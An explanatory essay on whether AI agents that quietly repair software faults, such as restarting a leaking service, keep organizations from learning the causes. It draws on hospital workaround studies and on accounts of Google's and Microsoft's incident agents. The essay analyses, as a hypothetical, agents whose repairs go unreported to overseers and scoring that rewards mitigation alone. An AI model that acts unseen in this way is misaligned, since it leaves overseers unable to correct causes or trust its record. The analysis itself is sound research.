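# Whether AI agents that quietly repair failures weaken the organizational learning that prevents them

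## What remediation agents do and what organizational learning is

A remediation agent is an AI system that detects or is told about a fault in a running service, decides how to respond and acts to restore the service, with or without human approval. Organizational learning is the process by which an organization changes how it works in response to what it finds out, especially from its own failures. Most research on organizational learning is about people at work, while most knowledge of remediation agents comes from software operations. Claims that connect the two therefore usually apply findings from one kind of work to the other.

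Suppose a company runs a payment service whose latest release never discards certain objects from memory, so the memory fills up in about three days. An agent monitors memory usage, and when usage passes a threshold at two in the morning, the agent restarts the service. Other copies of the service handle the traffic for a few seconds, and no customer notices. Three nights later, the agent restarts the service again.

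*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in service operations, uses nearly the same example to distinguish three terms. A fault is a condition that can cause incorrect behavior, an error is the incorrect internal state that results, and a failure is a departure of the delivered service from its specification. Here the fault is the code that holds on to the objects, and the error is the excess memory use. The restart keeps the failure from reaching customers.

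The restart is a mitigation, an action that ends the harm of an incident whether or not it removes the cause. Rolling back to the previous release is also a mitigation, but a more thorough one. Zhao and colleagues point out that a restart may bring response times down for a while and leave the fault in place, whereas a rollback takes the offending release out of service. The bad code is still in the company's repository, though, and the next release will bring it back unless somebody corrects it. How much a repair has to fix depends on what counts as the cause. The survey places the cause at the earliest point in the investigated chain of events where an operator could have acted, so a rollback counts as removing the cause if the investigation stops at the release, but not if it goes on to examine how the code passed review.

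Changing the code can also leave the cause in place. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Darin Pope, a host of the DevOps Paradox podcast, describes a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent adds a check for the missing value without investigating why it was missing.

The case also has two failure rates. The underlying failure rate is how often faults occur, including those repaired before anyone notices. For the leak, it is about ten a month. The visible failure rate is how often faults reach users or staff before being repaired, which for the leak is zero. If *u* faults occur each month and an agent repairs a share *r* of them in time, people see *u*(1 − *r*). With ten faults and 90 percent repaired, they see one. If the underlying rate then doubles to twenty and the agent repairs 95 percent, they still see one.

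Some of the restarts may be near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or timely repair. A restart would count as one if it came ten minutes before the service would have dropped a night's card payments, but not if it only affected an idle test server. After an outage that affects customers, a software team will often write an incident report, or postmortem, describing the failure, its causes and the changes meant to prevent another. Nobody has an occasion to write one about the leak, because the restarts keep it from causing such an outage.

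### Workarounds and the two orders of problem solving

People made repairs of this sort long before software did. A workaround is a departure from the prescribed way of working that gets a task done despite an obstacle. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, organizations rarely acknowledge workarounds, but one that co-workers see or hear about can lead to a redesign of the process it bypasses. The term fits agents only loosely. If a team's instructions prescribe a restart when memory runs high, an agent that restarts the software is following the procedure, even though the memory leak remains.

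A distinction from research on hospital nurses fits better. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) define first-order problem solving as compensating for a problem so that the task can go on, without doing anything about its cause. In second-order problem solving, the worker also acts on the cause. That may mean changing the process and checking that the change worked, or only telling the person or department responsible. Because nurses have so little time to spare, Tucker and Edmondson counted as second-order any behavior that called attention to the situation.

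By that lenient standard, an agent that only restarts the payment service is doing first-order problem solving, while one that also messages the engineers who own the code is doing second-order problem solving, even though it has not fixed the leak. Applying these terms from nursing to software is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the definitions depend on what happens to the cause, not on who or what made the repair.

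### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The best-known account of how organizations learn comes from Chris Argyris, who taught business and education at Harvard. He wrote in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) that an organization learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and that it must also be able to tell when it is failing to do so. His standard illustration is a thermostat that turns on the heat when the room drops below 68 degrees, without any check on whether 68 is the right setting. This is single-loop learning, which corrects an error but leaves the goals, rules and assumptions behind the action unchanged.

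Double-loop learning corrects the error by questioning and changing those goals, rules and assumptions. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), Argyris wrote that a thermostat would be capable of double-loop learning if it could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then explore whether some other temperature might heat the room more economically. The agent in the example works like an ordinary thermostat, but with a memory threshold instead of a temperature setting.

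Argyris coined the terms "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning, but he and Donald Schön borrowed the distinction from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Their formal version is narrower than the thermostat example suggests. In their book *Organizational Learning II*, single-loop learning changes strategies of action, or the assumptions beneath them, but not the values they serve. Double-loop learning changes the values as well. Their example of a single loop is a factory where inspectors find a defective product and tell the production engineers, who then change the specifications and methods. By this stricter definition, which requires a change in how the work is done, a thermostat hardly learns at all, and neither does a company whose agent keeps restarting the same service. *Can problem solving hinder organizational learning?* (2003), a summary of work by Tucker, Edmondson and Spear,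 similarly counts new knowledge as learning only once the organization acts differently because of it.

Second-order problem solving can still be single-loop learning. Suppose that an engineer hears about the leak and limits how many objects the service can keep. This is second-order problem solving because it acts on the cause, but it is single-loop learning because the team's idea of a healthy service has not changed. Double-loop learning would start if the team asked whether "no customer noticed" was the right standard for the service and began, for example, to count repairs as well as outages.

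Argyris thought that organizations seldom get this far, partly because of the systems they build to catch errors. He wrote in 1982 that quality controls, audits and management information systems all exist for single-loop learning. He described a large newspaper whose top managers were rivals and insisted that a tighter financial information system would help. A year after they installed it, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were now hidden in the new system, and the managers admitted that it had made their rivalry harder to deal with. The later article adds that accomplished professionals are often bad at learning from failure because they have so rarely failed. Both observations may apply to a company where software repairs most failures. But Argyris studied managers and consultants, and he attributed their difficulty to embarrassment and defensiveness, whereas people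 at such a company may fail to learn because they never hear about the fault.

Argyris and Schön hold that inquiry begins with surprise, when people get results they didn't expect. In their account, learning becomes organizational only when members inquire on the organization's behalf and the outcome enters its records, its routines or its members' shared picture of how things work. An organization can therefore know less than its members do. For example, a social service agency may keep sorting clients into categories that its own social workers know are inadequate. Similarly, one engineer at the payments company could know all about the leak without the company having learned anything.

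### Three meanings of "quiet"

A quiet repair restores service without news of the fault reaching anyone who could remove its cause. This can come about in three ways.

The agent may leave no record of the failure it repairs. If restarting a service erases the old process's logs, nobody can later reconstruct what happened.

The agent may also record everything in a log that nobody reads. The forty restarts are in a database, each with a time, a reason and a result, among many thousands of other entries marked as successful.

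Sometimes the people who read the record cannot fix the cause. The night operations staff may get a message after every restart and know that the service leaks, but the payments team owns the code and gets no message. Requiring agents to log every action creates a record, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads it or that it reaches the team that can fix the problem.

An agent that finds the leak and corrects the code on its own is a harder case. Nobody has to hear about the leak for it to be fixed. But if the underlying cause is how the team reviews its code, that cause remains, and the people who could change it have not heard about the leak.

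### What agents could do by late 2026

How often any of this can happen depends on how much agents are allowed to do on their own. In *AI in SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google distinguish five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | Investigate alerts, approve changes and carry them out |
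| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests causes | Approve every action and carry it out |
| L2, partial autonomy | Monitors, investigates and carries out changes | Approve each plan beforehand |
| L3, high autonomy | Detects, decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined scenarios | Handle novel situations |
| L4, full autonomy | Plans and carries out a sequence of actions, adapts it to results and manages the incident to its end | No required step during the incident |

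Google runs its own agent, AI Operator, at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The levels mainly determine who approves a change, and much less who hears about it afterwards. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that humans are "often notified" at L3, which allows for repairs that nobody hears about.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), an account by an engineer at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that agents in Microsoft's cloud network resolve more than 90 percent of incidents of well-understood types without human intervention, in minutes rather than the hours people had needed. Malik's scale also runs from 0 to 4, but its levels do not match Google's. At level 2 the agent acts first and a person reviews the action later, and at level 3 the agent handles approved categories of incident with no human involvement. The system logs every decision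 with a plain-language explanation for engineers to review, though repairs could still go unnoticed if nobody reads the log. The measures Malik lists for moving an agent to a higher level include its success rate, its speed and how often people override it, but not how often the same fault comes back.

Other companies keep a person in the process. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes three agents at the software company LaunchDarkly that take an alert through to a proposed code change: one investigates and writes a plan, another checks the plan and can reject it, and the last writes the code and asks the engineer on call to review it. The Amazon Web Services team that runs the coding tool Kiro is more cautious. Its agent investigates with read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and 96.9 percent of its tool calls only read data. The agent puts a diagnosis and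 a recommendation on the ticket, and an engineer decides what to do (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*).

Published research suggests that this caution is common. Of the 22 systems built on language models that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only advised people, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could change a running system. These counts probably understate the authority such systems have in practice, because the survey graded each system by the authority its evaluators had tested, not by what its designers intended. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) likewise reports that most automated repair still depends on manual approval or narrow rules, because a wrong repair can spread an outage, a harm that far outweighs the benefit of acting fast. By late 2026, then, agents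 were working unattended mainly on minor and familiar faults, such as a memory leak in a service that recovers after a restart.

The question is whether agents that quietly repair faults weaken the organizational learning that would otherwise prevent them. One view is that they do, because organizations learn from failures that people notice, and quiet repair keeps people from noticing them. Another is that agents help organizations learn, since they can investigate and record far more faults than people have time for, and free those people to work on causes. A third view is that only the silence is harmful, so an agent doesn't damage learning if it fixes a fault and tells someone who can remove the cause.

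## The view that quiet repair removes the signal organizations learn from

On this view, organizations remove the causes of failures mostly because the failures inconvenience someone. A person loses time or a customer complains, and someone with the authority to change something hears about it. An early enough repair spares everyone the trouble but also removes the reason to look for the cause. The main evidence for this view is one study of hospital nurses.

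### How nurses handle failures

Tucker and Edmondson watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed twelve nurses afterwards. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor staff are unlikely to explain the failures they saw. They counted 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. In 28 of these, someone had done a task wrongly or needlessly. The other 166 were problems, where a nurse could not carry out a task because something was missing or in the way. For example, supplies ran out, medications didn't arrive, and diabetic patients got regular meals. Few of the problems were technically hard to solve.

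For 93 percent of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to keep caring for the patient and nothing more. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took some from there. She told the researchers that on such trips she brings back several sets so that the other nurses have some too. Her patients got clean beds with little trouble, but nobody responsible for linen heard that it had run short, and the other unit now had less.

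Nurses who needed help tended to ask people they were socially close to rather than the people best able to correct the problem. They asked someone close for 42 percent of the problems and someone more distant, such as a physician, for only 7 percent. Asking someone close protected a nurse's reputation for coping and put off an unpleasant conversation with a doctor or manager, but it also nearly guaranteed that the cause of the problem would remain.

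This coping took an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift. *Designed for Workarounds*, a later study of two hospitals, reports that frontline staff spend at least 10 percent of their time working around such failures.

Only 7 percent of the nurses' responses counted as second-order problem solving, even by a lenient standard that included simply telling someone about the problem. In one case, an oncology nurse phoned the manager of the intensive care unit to explain how one of its special beds had ended up on her floor, and began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, an article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in PSQH, reports that a 2001 study led by Tucker found nearly the same proportions, but only one case in which anybody changed the system to stop the problem from recurring.

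### Why the fixes stay local

Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually count as strengths: individual vigilance, unit efficiency, and empowerment. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them, so each finishes her own tasks and leaves the shared process alone. Hospitals staff units so tightly that nurses have no time to trace a cause. When hospitals gave nurses more independence, they also took managers and other support staff out of daily work, leaving nurses alone with problems that began in departments they rarely dealt with. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to work through the day's disruptions on their own.

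The paper combines these findings in a diagram of causes and effects. The central part of the diagram is a balancing loop, a cycle in which a disturbance provokes a response that cancels it. An obstacle prompts a first-order fix, which removes both the obstacle and the pressure to do more. The obstacle then comes back because the conditions behind it haven't changed.

Each fix also makes a lasting remedy less likely. It takes time that the nurse might have spent on the cause. Seven of nine nurses also reported feeling gratified when they found a way around an obstacle, and someone who enjoys coping alone has less reason to involve others. The diagram includes three factors that counteract these effects: managers who are present and willing to help, a climate in which people can speak up without ridicule, and an organization that acts on what it hears. One nurse said that her colleagues had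 stopped suggesting changes because no one seemed to listen.

From day to day the arrangement looks stable. Tucker and Edmondson call the balance illusory because of burnout, which the diagram shows as a delayed effect of all that fixing. Exhaustion builds up slowly, reduces the effort that nurses put into causes even further, and eventually drives some of them out of the job. (Research on process improvement describes a related pattern, the capability trap, in which people work harder at the expense of improving how they work.)

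Tucker and Edmondson suggest that most managers would describe an ideal employee as someone who handles whatever comes up without bothering anyone. They prefer a "noisy complainer," who deals with the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department that the system has failed. They also recommend the "nosy troublemaker," who tells colleagues about their mistakes instead of quietly correcting them. An AI agent that restarts a leaking service and tells nobody is much closer to the managers' ideal than to either of these.

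The diagram is a theory built from observation and interviews. Tucker and Edmondson saw nurses fix problems without reporting them, but they did not track failure rates over time, so they could not show that units with more quick fixes went on to have more failures.

### What happens to the signal

Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff members at a Canadian teaching hospital about safety problems they could resolve themselves. Most said they fixed such problems and forgot them, although the hospital's instructions asked staff to report potential as well as actual harm. One nurse educator described colleagues who would open five or six dry alcohol swabs, find a wet one and move on, until somebody asked why so many were dry. In another case, a patient received short-acting insulin instead of long-acting. The team caught the mistake early, the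 patient was fine, and a resident concluded that there was nothing to report.

In these interviews, repetition made problems attract less attention. A resident said that radiology requests got lost "all the time" and that no one ever reported it. *Translating concerns into action*, an evaluation of a program on medical wards, describes staff so used to common problems that they no longer saw them as abnormal, and managers who knew they paid attention to only the most serious incidents.

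Successful fixes also influence managers who do hear about the problem. For *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*, Morrison (2009) spent about 100 days over 20 months with a company that was introducing lean manufacturing at its engine plant. The new method required engineers and maintenance staff to plan changes with production workers. The plant had too few engineers and maintenance staff for this, so they started to plan without the production workers, which was quicker. This worked, at least for a while. An engineer reported that a measure of whether finished parts met their stock targets had risen from 70 to 94 percent.

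The production team still wanted more support staff and told the plant's managers so in one bullet point of a 23-slide progress report. The managers liked the report so much that they sent the team to present it to senior executives. By then it had 42 slides, and the one with the request was gone. Within months, the team had dropped some of the new practices and performance had declined after its early gains. Workers had complained about the shortage repeatedly, and nobody had hidden it. In Morrison's account, the good results made the complaints seem less urgent. An agent with an excellent repair record could weaken the effect of its own reports in the same way, so reporting failures may not be enough.

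The best evidence on cause and effect is a laboratory experiment by Tucker, *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (2016). Nurses were asked to administer medication, unaware that two of the supplies they needed were missing. Tucker randomly placed half the nurses near a small pharmacy that stocked the supplies and half far away. Those far away were more likely to contribute an idea for improving the process. Because the placement was random, differences between the nurses are unlikely to explain the result, so the easy fix itself made nurses less likely to contribute ideas to the organization.

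However, nurses far from the pharmacy, who faced the difficult fix, were also less likely to get the missing supplies in a way that hospital policy allowed. The room contained syringes with the wrong markings for insulin, which a nurse could use after a calculation. *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?* (Tucker, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one set of conditions 26 percent of the nurses took this shortcut, and 22 percent of those who did gave the simulated patient ten times the right dose. In a second experiment, nurses with a difficult fix were more likely to choose a safe one if they could easily reach the person in charge of the process. Tucker therefore suggests that hospitals could deliberately make problems hard to work around, as long as staff can easily reach whoever can solve them. The equivalent for software would be to keep an agent from restarting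 a service until an engineer had looked at it, which would preserve the signal but subject customers to outages.

### The nurses' model applied to an agent

Nobody in these studies worked alongside an AI agent, so applying Tucker and Edmondson's model to one requires an inference at every step. Some steps apply to agents much better than others.

The balancing loop applies to agents almost unchanged, with the memory leak as the obstacle and the restart as the fix. An agent can run this loop faster than any nurse, and at any hour.

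Lack of time may not limit agents as it does nurses. A nurse who phones the supply department has less time for her patients, but an agent can restart a service and open a ticket in the same minute, and a company that needs more capacity can run more copies of it. The engineers who would have to read the tickets are then the ones short of time.

Agents have no obvious counterpart to gratification, but the company may supply a substitute if it rewards successful repairs with more autonomy whether or not the faults return, as Microsoft does in Malik's account.

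Fear of seeming incompetent should also matter less, because an agent, unlike a nurse asking for help, has no reputation to protect. It will report failures about as often as its instructions and tools lead it to. The people around it do have reputations, though, and a team whose service needs ten restarts a month may be reluctant to share that number.

The organizational conditions of vigilance, efficiency and empowerment fit agents rather well, because companies deploy agents to deal with trouble on the spot, cheaply and without supervision. Empowerment is the closest match. When agents have more autonomy, the people with a broad view of the system and enough authority to change another team's work are no longer involved in daily operations. Tucker and Edmondson noticed that managers found out about problems by being physically on the unit, but no manager is present when an agent restarts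 a payment service at two in the morning.

Nurses were well aware of the problems they worked around, so the researchers could learn about the linen by talking to them. Similarly, an engineer who restarts a service by hand and tells no one still knows that it leaks, and may bring it up months later when the team plans a rewrite. When an agent restarts the service, there may be a line in a log but no person who knows about the leak.

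The biggest difference between nurses and agents is burnout. Among nurses, burnout makes the problems worse but eventually exposes them, because people complain and resign, and hospitals struggle to replace them. The signal is slow and vague, and a manager who loses three nurses may not connect this with the linen. Agents don't burn out, which removes one obstacle to working on causes but also removes the pressure that would eventually have exposed the problems. The apparent balance could therefore last much longer than it does on a hospital ward, until the company reaches some other limit, such as the agent's budget or a fault that the agent cannot repair.

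### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how long quiet repair could hide a growing problem and how the problem might surface. Suppose a company's systems produce 20 faults a week, and the number grows by 5 percent a week because new releases add causes and nobody removes the old ones. An agent tries to repair every fault and fixes 95 percent before anyone notices. After *t* weeks the underlying failure rate is 20 × 1.05^*t* a week, and the visible rate is one twentieth of that. Suppose also that the agent can attempt at most 100 repairs a week, perhaps because of a spending cap. Any further faults go straight to users and staff.

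| Week | Underlying faults | Visible faults if repairs have no limit | Visible faults with at most 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 38 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 26 | 71 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 33 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 36 | 116 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| 40 | 141 | 7.0 | 45.8 |

By week 26 there are about 71 faults a week, more than three times as many as at the start, and people see fewer than four of them. The visible rate grows by the same percentage as the underlying rate, so staff could in principle detect the trend, but the small numbers make it hard to notice. Both rates double in about 14 weeks. In that time, staff would see faults rise from 20 a week to 40 without the agent, but only from one to two with it. If faults occur independently and at random, a service that averages one visible fault a week will have two or more in about a quarter of all weeks anyway, so the doubling looks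 like chance.

The agent reaches its limit in week 33. Visible faults rise from one a week to five over those 33 weeks, then to 46 in the next seven. Woods (2019), a resilience engineering researcher, uses the term "risk of saturation" for the danger that grows as a system uses up its remaining capacity to respond. Here the visible rate gives hardly any warning that capacity is running out, much as an autopilot can hide a worsening imbalance by compensating for it until it no longer can. A weekly count of repairs would have given plenty of warning, since it climbs from 19 to 95 over the same 33 weeks.

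The dramatic result depends mostly on the assumption that faults multiply. *Negotiating Priorities on the Shopfloor*, a study of maintenance workers, describes how they forgot minor faults that colleagues had mentioned in passing. Some colleagues then stopped mentioning them, and small flaws could grow into serious ones as a result. This is some evidence from factories that neglected faults get worse, but not that they grow by 5 percent a week or that the same happens in software. If the number of faults instead rises by one each week, the agent reaches its limit in week 80, and in week 40 people still see only three faults.

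If the number of faults stays at 20 a week indefinitely, people see one of them each week and the agent never reaches its limit. The company still pays for 19 repairs a week that it might have made unnecessary, and it still doesn't know why its systems fail. But this doesn't lead to a crisis, and leaving the causes in place could be sensible if the repairs are cheap and the causes are expensive to remove.

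The example also assumes that the agent's success rate stays at 95 percent however many faults there are, that its repairs cause no new faults, and that all faults are equally serious. It assumes, too, that nobody removes causes whether people see one fault a week or five, which is the point in dispute. If staff who saw 20 faults a week would have started to remove causes, the agent is responsible for the growth in faults, as the signal view holds. If they would have been too busy restarting services, faults would have grown without the agent as well, and customers would have suffered far more of them.

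### The objection from resilience engineering

Resilience engineering is the study of how people keep complex systems working in conditions that nobody fully planned for. Its researchers tend to see local fixes as the reason things go well. Erik Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite write in a white paper on health care available from NHS England (2015) that some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force, and that staff who tried to follow all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt. Patients usually get good care because clinicians keep adjusting their work to the circumstances. The same adjustments also contribute to occasional failures, so an organization cannot suppress them without losing the successes too.

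The white paper also challenges the idea that a fix leaves "the cause" in place. It uses "causality credo" for the belief that every bad outcome has causes that people can find and treat. In a hospital, it argues, bad outcomes more often come from ordinary variations in people's work that happen to combine. If so, the nurse who fetches linen from another unit is doing an unwritten part of her job rather than concealing a defect, and under the signal view she would have to report ordinary work. One nurse whom Hewitt and Chreim interviewed said that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every near miss.

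Some workarounds are better than the rule. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), a review of 58 studies, describes nurses who gave medication early because the patient would otherwise have received it four hours late. In one hospital's electronic system, the orders to start and to stop a drug looked alike, so nurses stamped "STOP" on a paper chart. But there is little evidence that such practices help. Few of the studies measured any outcome, and none measured a benefit to patient safety. One found that nurses who skipped the check of a patient's identity were more likely to make an error with intravenous drugs.

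Tucker and colleagues tried to fill that gap in a 2020 study. They surveyed more than 4,000 nurses about how often their units ran into operational failures, such as missing supplies, and how often staff used workarounds. They compared the answers with audits of pressure injuries (bedsores) among more than 21,000 patients on 262 units. Pressure injuries are a reasonable test because nurses can mostly prevent them, but only by checking and turning patients regularly, which takes time. The researchers had expected more injuries on units with more workarounds but found no significant relationship overall. A pattern appeared when they also accounted for how often failures occurred. The table gives the average number of pressure injuries per 100 patients.

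| | Few workarounds | Many workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Few operational failures | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Many operational failures | 2.6 | 2.5 |

On units with reliable supplies and equipment, a one-standard-deviation increase in workarounds was associated with about a 50% higher risk of patient harm, presumably because nurses there were cutting corners. Where supplies and equipment often failed, workarounds had no clear effect on harm, probably because some helped patients and others hurt them. Tucker and colleagues warn that a hospital might harm patients if it reduces workarounds without also reducing failures.

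An agent's restarts respond to real faults, so the bottom row is the closer comparison. By analogy, a company with many faults that switched off its agent to restore the signal would probably just have more outages. This is a good argument against the crudest version of the signal view, which holds that less repair means more learning.

### How far the objection reaches

The pressure-injury study measured how workarounds affect patients in the short run, but not whether a hospital's failures became rarer, which is what the signal view is about. Results were best on units with few failures and few workarounds, and a unit can get there only if somebody removes the causes of failures. Two correlations in the survey hint at how that happens. Units with more workarounds also had more failures (0.36), and units whose leaders responded to nurses' concerns had fewer (−0.51). Both fit the diagram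 that Tucker and Edmondson drew in 2003. But the same nurses supplied all of these ratings, and frequent failures could just as well cause workarounds as result from them.

The white paper's argument about causes is also weaker for software than for hospitals. The paper accepts that technological systems, unlike people and organizations, consist of parts that either work or fail, and that engineers can sometimes trace an accident to one failed part, such as a memory leak. The argument is somewhat stronger for explaining why a team's reviews keep missing memory leaks, because that question is about people. Not all safety researchers accept the white paper's approach. *Safety III* (2026) describes it as the opposite of the systems engineering approach to safety.

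Resilience engineers have described how skilled adaptation can mislead. Mary Patterson and Robert Wears studied a hospital pharmacy that prepares chemotherapy for children, a case summarized in Psych Safety's *Resilience and Precarious Success*. Demand had risen sharply while resources stayed the same. One expert pharmacist kept up by mixing stable drugs a day ahead and leaving the door ajar so that he could overhear which patients were getting worse. These workarounds never appeared in an incident report because they hadn't failed, and the hospital's leaders took years without a serious accident as evidence of safety. The better the pharmacist coped, the harder it was to see how close the pharmacy was to its limits, which Patterson and Wears call the tragedy of adaptability. An agent that repairs 95 percent of faults could put a company in the same position, though applying the pharmacist's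 case to software is again an inference.

Resilience engineering's recommendations also depend on somebody noticing the adjustments. The white paper urges managers to leave their desks and study how everyday work succeeds, because whatever goes wrong has probably gone right many times before. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory likewise treats workarounds as useful evidence of flaws in a system, and adds that they become hard to detect once staff accept them as normal. Good workarounds need to be noticed as much as bad ones. Debono and colleagues found that a workaround can lead to a better rule, but someone has to hear about it first. Suppose an agent finds that moving traffic away from the payment service before each restart prevents a few failed payments. If it tells no one, the company's written instructions will still prescribe the worse procedure, and the next engineer to restart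 the service by hand will follow them.

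## The view that agents help organizations learn

On this view, organizations fail to learn from the repairs people make because people are busy and seldom write down what they fixed, whereas agents record their work and can search the records later. Tucker and Edmondson had to watch nurses for 239 hours to count 194 failures, but a company can count the faults an agent repairs with a database query. The argument comes mostly from companies that build or run remediation agents, so nearly all the evidence for it is about software.

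### What agents add

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. Every action also carries the agent's own identity, separate from any engineer's. People leave much poorer records. When Google's engineers handle an incident, the evidence of what they did is scattered among chat messages, notes and typed commands. Piecing it together by hand is slow and often leaves gaps, so Google built an AI system to do it. Malik describes agents at Microsoft that also capture the state of a network device before changing it, which helps when a repair would otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

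A complete log would also give a company its underlying failure rate, which it can't learn from people who fix things and forget them.

Agents have no reputation to protect, either. Brendan Burns, a technical fellow at Microsoft, told GeekWire that agents are "a little bit less emotionally attached" and don't feel the pressure when a manager wants a root cause quickly. Burns was talking about diagnosis, so it is an inference that the same detachment makes agents readier to report faults. Closer evidence comes from LaunchDarkly, which gave agents that use its tools a way to report a bug, a missing capability or a confusing error when they run into it. Each report triggers an automated investigation. Engineers who spotted the same problems usually never filed a ticket, and the company was losing the agents' signals too until it added this channel.

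Searching past incidents is useful because so many of them repeat. *TSG Suggester* (2026) states that a large share of incidents in cloud services are repeat problems for which a correct procedure already exists. At Lenovo, the diagnostic system described in *OpsAgent* (2025) processed 10,492 incidents in 53 days, or nearly 200 a day. About 70 percent were routine, mainly recurring types such as full disks. At that volume, an engineer who is on call one week in eight sees only a small part of the incidents.

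Agents can also investigate a single incident more thoroughly than people usually have time to. Somarouthu describes an alarm at Kiro that looked like a capacity problem affecting an entire AI model. The agent matched every error to the record of where the system had routed the request, and found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from two of the service's isolated sections. This exposed a bug in software that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night, in the middle of an incident and across dozens of accounts.

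Finally, agents spare people routine repairs. Microsoft reports that its Azure SRE Agent handled more than 35,000 internal incidents autonomously in nine months and saved over 50,000 developer hours. Microsoft (2026) reports that by August 2026 the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 of the company's services. Malik and the Google paper both predict that engineers will turn to novel failures and improvements to the system, though the saved hours may go elsewhere.

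### How Google's AI Operator works

Papapanagiotou and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of such an agent, AI Operator, which responds first to alerts from Google's services. For each alert, it runs several investigations in parallel, forming and testing hypotheses about the cause, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents. It can use the team's playbook, automated signals such as an unusual reading from a monitoring tool, and written instructions for particular mitigations. For complicated incidents, it can start more agents to examine parts of the problem. Engineers can follow its reasoning on a central screen and redirect it at any step.

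AI Operator then selects a mitigation but cannot carry it out itself. It sends a request to a separate Actuation Agent, which turns the request into a concrete plan and rehearses it without changing anything. The Actuation Agent also checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action already under way. If the risk looks high, it withdraws AI Operator's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the plan. Engineers have an emergency control that pauses all the agents' actions at once.

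After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops. If not, it investigates again and tries another mitigation. When it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer and posts its whole investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch.

Restarting the leaking payment service would pass this check, because the memory alert would clear. Malik's agents watch for the failure to return over an adjustable period after each repair, but if that period were shorter than three days, they would miss a leak that takes three days to fill the memory.

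AI Operator has now run on thousands of incidents, and Google keeps a trace of every run. A language model grades the runs against ideal human responses. Engineers supply part of this reference data during their normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system lists the mitigations the engineer appears to have applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the list. A stricter automatic check covers the final action. For example, advice to roll back counts as correct only if it names the right program and version.

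The reference answers are therefore mitigations. If engineers have always dealt with the leak by restarting the service, a restart counts as correct, and an agent that restarts the service every third night will get a full score each time.

### Detectr and the reported effects

Another of Google's systems, Detectr, finds failures instead of repairing them. Conventional monitoring mostly catches kinds of failure that engineers already know about, because engineers tend to add alerts after something has gone wrong. Detectr reads social media posts, support requests and product forums. It discards irrelevant posts, groups those that seem to describe the same problem, drops groups that look like noise and writes a structured report for the appropriate team. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use it, and it was the main way engineers learned of many outages.

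Detectr helps organizations learn by alerting engineers to failures that their monitoring missed. However, it relies on complaints from users, so it will not reveal faults that an agent repairs before they affect anyone.

The paper reports four effects, each for a different tool or part of one.

| Reported effect | System | What Google measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time to mitigate | Incident Hypothesis, which suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call | Average time to mitigate, in an A/B test (a comparison of work with and without the tool) |
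| About 44 percent less time to mitigate | Investigation Dashboards, which gather the evidence about an incident on one screen | Average time to mitigate, for the incidents the dashboards support |
| 195 percent more findings | The anomaly detection inside Investigation Dashboards | Number of findings, where engineers had previously gathered data by hand |
| Hundreds of hours less impact on customers | Detectr | Total across the outages it helped to detect |

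The paper gives no measured effect for AI Operator. The first three figures come from tools that help an engineer investigate a fault somebody already knows about, so they are little evidence about repairs that happen without people.

The 10 percent figure has the best support because it comes from a test with a comparison group. The paper doesn't explain what the 44 percent figure was measured against. The 195 percent increase means nearly three times as many findings, but a finding is an unusual pattern in the data and may not be a fault. In its discussion of monitoring, the paper warns that statistical anomalies in noisy systems don't always correspond to an effect on users.

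### From an alert to a code change

LaunchDarkly's three agents come closer to prevention, because they produce a proposed change to the code. The investigating agent opens a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, only if it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real and that someone can act on it. The agent that checks the plan can reject or rewrite it.

Salem writes that the handoffs between agents were harder to get right than the reasoning inside each one. Coordinating the work through reactions to Slack messages proved fragile and impossible to audit. Anyone can inspect a ticket's status, and Salem advises that whenever an agent closes a ticket or sets it aside for a person, it add a comment explaining why.

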